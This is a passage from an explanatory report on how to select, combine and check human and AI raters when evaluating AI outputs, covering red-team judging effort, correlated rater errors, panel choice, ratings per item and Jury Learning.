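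The STAR study used a more careful procedure. Two raters judged each conversation and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate judgment. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three judgments rather than replacing the first two with the third. Judging took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 hours spent on attacks, so a company that budgets only for attacks may be funding about half of the work.

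Judging a model's answer sometimes takes a specialist, even when anyone could have made the attack. An ordinary tester can ask for instructions to make a weapon but may not know whether they would work. Ganguli and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it to grow as models become more capable, because people will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. The team's independence also matters. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that an internal team may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a release, because of its conflicting interests.

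### What automation leaves to people

Automated red teaming uses AI models to generate attacks, and often to decide which ones worked. It suits failures that are easy to recognise but take many attempts to trigger. If a flaw appears in one attempt in 100, a program that makes 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly trigger it, so paying people to do the same adds little.

But the program can trigger a failure without detecting it. It could generate thousands of conversations between Singaporean prisoners and label them all harmless, unless the model judging them checked which names went with which crimes. People are therefore most useful for finding the first example of a new kind of failure, which machines can then use to generate more. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand testers' prompts into a larger set for automatic testing. OpenAI still used human experts alongside automated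 search for GPT-5.6.

Security testing of computer networks also supports using both people and AI agents. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an AI agent missed some security holes that people found. The weaker human testers also missed opportunities, because they relied too heavily on automated tools and didn't check the results. Newer agents may miss less, but a human tester who only passes on a tool's output doesn't find anything beyond what the tool found.

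Automation also makes it more important who writes the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that people still shape the results of an automated search by deciding what to look for. If a company replaces ten testers with many copies of one model, all following one person's instructions, it may have replaced ten points of view with one, especially since AI models tend to share mistakes. It could recover some variety by having specialists in different fields and languages write separate instructions. It could then count how many failures each set finds that the others miss.

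## Choosing and combining raters for a given task

A company can't choose suitable raters until it knows what question they will answer, and a single output can raise several. Suppose a model tells someone with high blood pressure that taking ibuprofen is their own decision, and adds a joke about fussy doctors. Raters could check the medical facts, decide whether the reply breaks the company's written rules on health advice, or estimate how many people would find the joke offensive. They could also consider how far an assistant should respect a person's wish to take risks with their own health, which people may disagree about even when they agree on the facts. Coyne recommends separating such questions and giving each its own raters, instructions and method of combining ratings. This costs more, and the company still has to decide how much weight to give each result.

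| Task | Likeness to seek | Likeness to avoid | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a technical fact | Knowledge of the subject | Same gaps in training, same sources, same software | Majority vote, or the best rater if one is clearly better |
| Applying a written policy | Same reading of the policy | Same misreading of it | Majority vote, which the designers may overrule |
| Estimating a population's judgment | Likeness to that population | A shared leaning that the population lacks | Share of votes, weighted to match the population |
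| Settling a contested value question | Likeness to the people affected | Agreement with the company as a condition of hiring | A rule fixed before anyone votes |

It isn't always obvious whether a task has one right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check. The method divides the variation in labels into four parts: item difficulty, raters' lasting tendencies, momentary lapses, and the fit between a particular rater and a particular item. It then assesses whether the labels look like attempts at one shared answer or like stable personal answers. Asking some people the same question twice helps separate lasting differences from lapses. The paper demonstrates the method on labels for how two sentences relate logically, so using it on safety or preference ratings goes beyond what has been demonstrated.

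### Facts and written policies

Raters who check a technical fact need to know the subject. Among those who do, the company should look for people who make different mistakes, such as pharmacists and nurses, or pharmacists who use different reference works. The experiments on separate estimates suggest that mixing ages or nationalities is a poor substitute, though they didn't involve AI outputs.

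*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a way to save money on fact-checking. Two people labelled each sentence of an answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four labels matched, another two did. Nobody else checks a sentence once the first two raters agree, so any mistake they share goes uncorrected. If two raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, about 6 per cent of the labels they agree on will be wrong. With an error correlation (rho) of 0.3, this rises to 11 per cent. The first two raters should therefore come from groups that tend to make different mistakes.

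The same project gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences had received. This suits medical advice, where one false sentence can do harm, but it increases false alarms. If the panel wrongly flags 2 per cent of accurate sentences, it will flag 18 per cent of accurate ten-sentence answers.

Complicated voting rules may add little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven companies on four sets of questions. Weighting their votes by accuracy never gained more than 0.2 percentage points over a simple majority, and on three of the four sets the best single judge beat the whole panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These results are for AI judges, and human panels may gain more from voting if their errors are less alike, but a company should still check whether its best rater outperforms the panel.

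Similar raters are most useful for applying a written policy, because the designers' reading of it is correct by definition. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a sensible order of work. Annotators first tried about 50 items, which exposed missing and ambiguous rules. The researchers then answered questions and revised the guidelines before five people labeled each item independently.

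Afterwards, the five raters each gave a different label on only about 1 per cent of items, which the researchers took as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two plausible readings would split five people into two groups, not five. A better check is for the designers to label some of the divided items themselves and ask raters on each side which rule they applied. Labelling some unanimous items as well would help catch rules that all the raters had misread in the same way.

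### Populations and contested values

To estimate how a population would judge an output, a company needs enough raters who resemble that population. If 30 per cent of people would find a joke offensive, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure within nine percentage points of that, but a sample of ten will usually come only within 28.

Weighting can correct for a pool of raters that doesn't match the population. Suppose 80 per cent of raters are under 35, compared with 40 per cent of the population, and that 20 per cent of younger people and 50 per cent of older people object to a joke. The raw share of objections is 26 per cent, but weighting each age group by its share of the population raises it to 38 per cent. This works only for recorded traits, and it makes the result depend heavily on a few older raters. Studies of AI rating have shown that the make-up of a pool can change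 the outcome, but weighting comes from opinion polling.

Raters asked "Do you find this offensive?" give a personal opinion, while raters asked "Would most people find this offensive?" make a prediction, so a company shouldn't combine the two kinds of answers in one count.

For contested value questions, the raters should be a random or representative selection of the people the decision affects. Majority vote is the usual way to combine their judgments. The losers can accept the result more easily if they have a fair chance of winning on other questions, but that justification fails when the same minority loses every time. The company could then require support from both sides, as Community Notes does, or give the minority extra weight. It should choose the rule in advance so that it can't pick whichever one produces the answer it wants.

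The case for this procedure rests on political philosophy more than on experiments, which can't measure accuracy where there is no agreed answer. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents a decision as the public's while keeping control of it.

### Measuring shared errors

For tasks with right answers, a company can measure error correlation instead of guessing it from people's backgrounds. It mixes items with known answers into the ordinary work without marking them, gives the same ones to every rater, and collects judgments before anyone discusses them. For each pair of raters, using the same four counts as Yule's Q (a for both right, d for both wrong, b and c for only one right),

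rho = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

If two people each get 80 of 400 items wrong, they should share about 16 errors by chance. If they share 35, the correlation between their errors (rho) is 0.30.

The company then averages rho separately for pairs of raters from the same background and pairs from different backgrounds. If rho is clearly higher for same-background pairs, mixing backgrounds should reduce shared errors. If rho is equally high for both, the cause is probably something all the raters have in common, such as a misleading guideline, a search tool or a set of very hard items, and recruiting different people is unlikely to help much.

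Studies comparing AI judges from the same and different makers disagree on how well the maker's name predicts similarity. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, found an average rho of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. In Kohli's study the gap was only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. The closest human equivalent is Baars's small student thesis, which found no significant difference for demographic traits and didn't involve AI outputs.

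Kohli also estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges. The comparison may overstate people's advantage, because the "correct" answers were the majority views of the same crowd and the calculation treated crowd members as interchangeable.

When raters are all too lenient, their errors can be correlated even if they don't share gaps in knowledge. Suppose raters wrongly reject 5 per cent of true claims but wrongly accept 40 per cent of false ones. If half the claims are false, rho will be about 0.18 even if the raters' errors are independent among true claims and among false claims. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with this problem in repeated AI ratings by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. A company that finds a high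 rho only in the combined figures should try stricter instructions before it looks for new raters.

Planted items can reveal careless work too. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, Google inserted false error marks into translations that raters were reviewing. Most raters deleted them, but a minority kept about 80 per cent of them.

For human raters, 300 planted items is a reasonable minimum and 500 is a better target, with more needed if errors are rare. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of judges stabilised at about 200 to 300 items and became considerably more precise by 500, but those figures come from AI judges that were wrong about a third of the time. Raters who are right 95 per cent of the time would each make only 15 errors on 300 items, and two of them would share fewer than one by chance, which is too few to measure. The items must also resemble the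 real work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that predicting how a panel will perform in a new field requires labelled examples from that field.

### A choice between two panels

In this invented example, a company wants five raters for each medical claim. It tests ten pharmacists and ten nurses on 400 planted claims. Eighty of the claims mislead most pharmacists and 80 mislead most nurses, but only 28 mislead most of both groups. Pharmacists and nurses are each right 35 per cent of the time on the claims that mislead their own group. On the rest, pharmacists are right 90 per cent of the time and nurses 86 per cent. Average rho is 0.29 between two pharmacists, 0.23 between two nurses and 0.05 between a pharmacist and a nurse.

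| | Five pharmacists | Three pharmacists and two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of members | 79% | 78% |
| Average rho | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Majority right | 84% | 87% |

The last row is a direct count and doesn't rely on the normal approximation. Since everyone has judged the same claims, the company can form every possible panel of each kind from its 20 raters and count how often the majority was right. It should choose the mixed panel, whose three-point lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. With only 100 planted claims, the uncertainty would be about three points, as large as the lead.

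Hiring more pharmacists would be an expensive alternative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated judgments that equal m independent ones:

m(1 − rho) / (1 − m × rho).

To match three independent raters, the company would need five people if rho is 0.14, but 17 if it is 0.29. The nurses can also be much less accurate than the pharmacists. If they did worse on the ordinary claims, their overall accuracy could fall from 76 to about 64 per cent before the mixed panel lost its lead. A different set of misleading claims could reverse the choice, so the company should repeat the test when the work changes.

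### More items or more raters

A company comparing two models with a fixed number of ratings can have a few raters judge each of many items, or many raters judge each of fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks*, a March 2026 Google Research post by Korn and Welty, reports that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. It also reports that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the company divides them well.

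*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest rating budget that could reliably tell two simulated models apart. One model answered as people did and the other was slightly off. The study simulated the ratings using patterns from real datasets. It scored the models in several ways, including how often each matched the most popular human answer and how closely each reproduced the full spread of answers.

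| Dataset | Popular answer: total ratings | Popular answer: raters per item | Full spread: total ratings | Full spread: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

One or two raters per item did best for matching the popular answer, so the advice to use more than ten applies mainly when the spread of opinion matters. Even then, the table's figures are a poor guide, because a budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only eight items, too few real conversations to represent everything people ask a chatbot. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the narrowest margin of error on the spread, five to seven raters per item did best in these three datasets.

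Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. All this evidence is about AI evaluation, but Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their results on newly collected ratings, and their simulated raters answer independently. The work also concerns comparisons between models. Adding items doesn't help a company decide whether one particular answer is dangerous. For that, the company needs a good panel to judge that answer.

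### Stating whose judgments count

Every method of combining ratings gives some people more influence than others, usually without anyone deciding who they should be. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a designer decide explicitly by filling the seats of a 12-member jury according to traits, for example six women and six men, or four seats for people from the group that a comment is about. A model trained on earlier ratings then predicts how individual raters with those traits would judge a new comment. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages. The designer can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

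Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by about five people. A standard model that made the same prediction for every rater missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding only group traits reduced this error to 0.81, while adding each rater's own history reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rater, which is consistent with the later studies of demographics and ratings.

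The researchers also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and about 14 per cent of decisions differed from those of the standard model. Some of these differences may have come from better predictions rather than the new juries, since the comparison changed both. The study didn't test whether the new decisions were better. The jurors never read the new comments, so they can't correct a predicted vote that is wrong or no longer reflects their view.

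*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared Jury Learning with newer methods on five datasets. Jury Learning often came second, but did much worse on toxicity. The paper's own system, which sends different groups' ratings through different parts of the model, did best where raters disagreed a lot and demographic traits predicted their answers. On chatbot safety, where those traits had little influence, a fine-tuned language model did better. Many of the raters in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the results provide little evidence of how well these methods predict the ratings of new people.

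Coyne counts Jury Learning as an example of giving raters authority, but a designer who can keep changing the jury's composition until the verdict is convenient still holds that authority. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a company could use the method to avoid blame, and propose publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can challenge it.

### Discussion and records

For all four tasks, raters should record a judgment before they hear anyone else's. The company can then measure shared errors, and it still has the original opinions if discussion goes badly. The evidence that discussion quickly narrows opinion comes from estimation experiments. In the closest test with AI outputs, people who judged AI debates gained nothing from talking afterwards. It is therefore best for raters to discuss only the items they disagree on, and they should give a second private judgment afterwards,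 as the mock-jury results suggest.

The advice to avoid having only one member of a minority in a group also comes from mock juries, where the evidence for it is mixed. Following it does no harm when raters meet and the pool includes enough minority raters, but collecting ratings privately is a better safeguard against unequal influence.

Keeping each rater's label, instead of only the winning one, helps a company see where its AI judge is least reliable. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation and all agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On a yes-or-no version of the task, an AI judge scored 0.93 for matching the human verdict when all five had agreed, but about 0.76 when only two had.

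The record should also show which pool each rater came from. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts, but could not run the same comparison on another dataset, HelpSteer2, because it contains only combined scores. Individual labels also let a company revisit a verdict when it discovers an error that raters shared. Similarly, *JABER* (2026), a method for combining human and AI judgments, treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and reassesses both possibilities as each new judgment arrives.

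### What careful selection costs

Specialists are expensive, and some combinations of traits are rare. Among the 11,262 raters in Gordon and colleagues' test data, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative. If 20 raters each spend two minutes on each of 300 planted items, the test takes 200 hours of paid work, and someone must first establish the right answers.

Demographic records create a privacy risk. Gordon and colleagues point out that traits such as sexual orientation may be relevant to a jury but are highly private, and that an attacker could link anonymized records to real people. Removing names doesn't protect someone whose combination of traits is unique in the pool. A company should collect only the traits it will use, tell raters how it will use them, and store them apart from the ratings. For factual tasks it may not need demographic data, because it can choose panels using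 the measured correlations between raters' errors. But 20 raters form 190 pairs, and some will look independent by chance, so the company should check its chosen panel on new items.

Discussion is the slowest part. Five raters who each spend three minutes per item on 1,000 items need 250 hours in total. A ten-minute discussion of every item would add 833 hours, while discussing only the 100 items they disagree on most would add 83.
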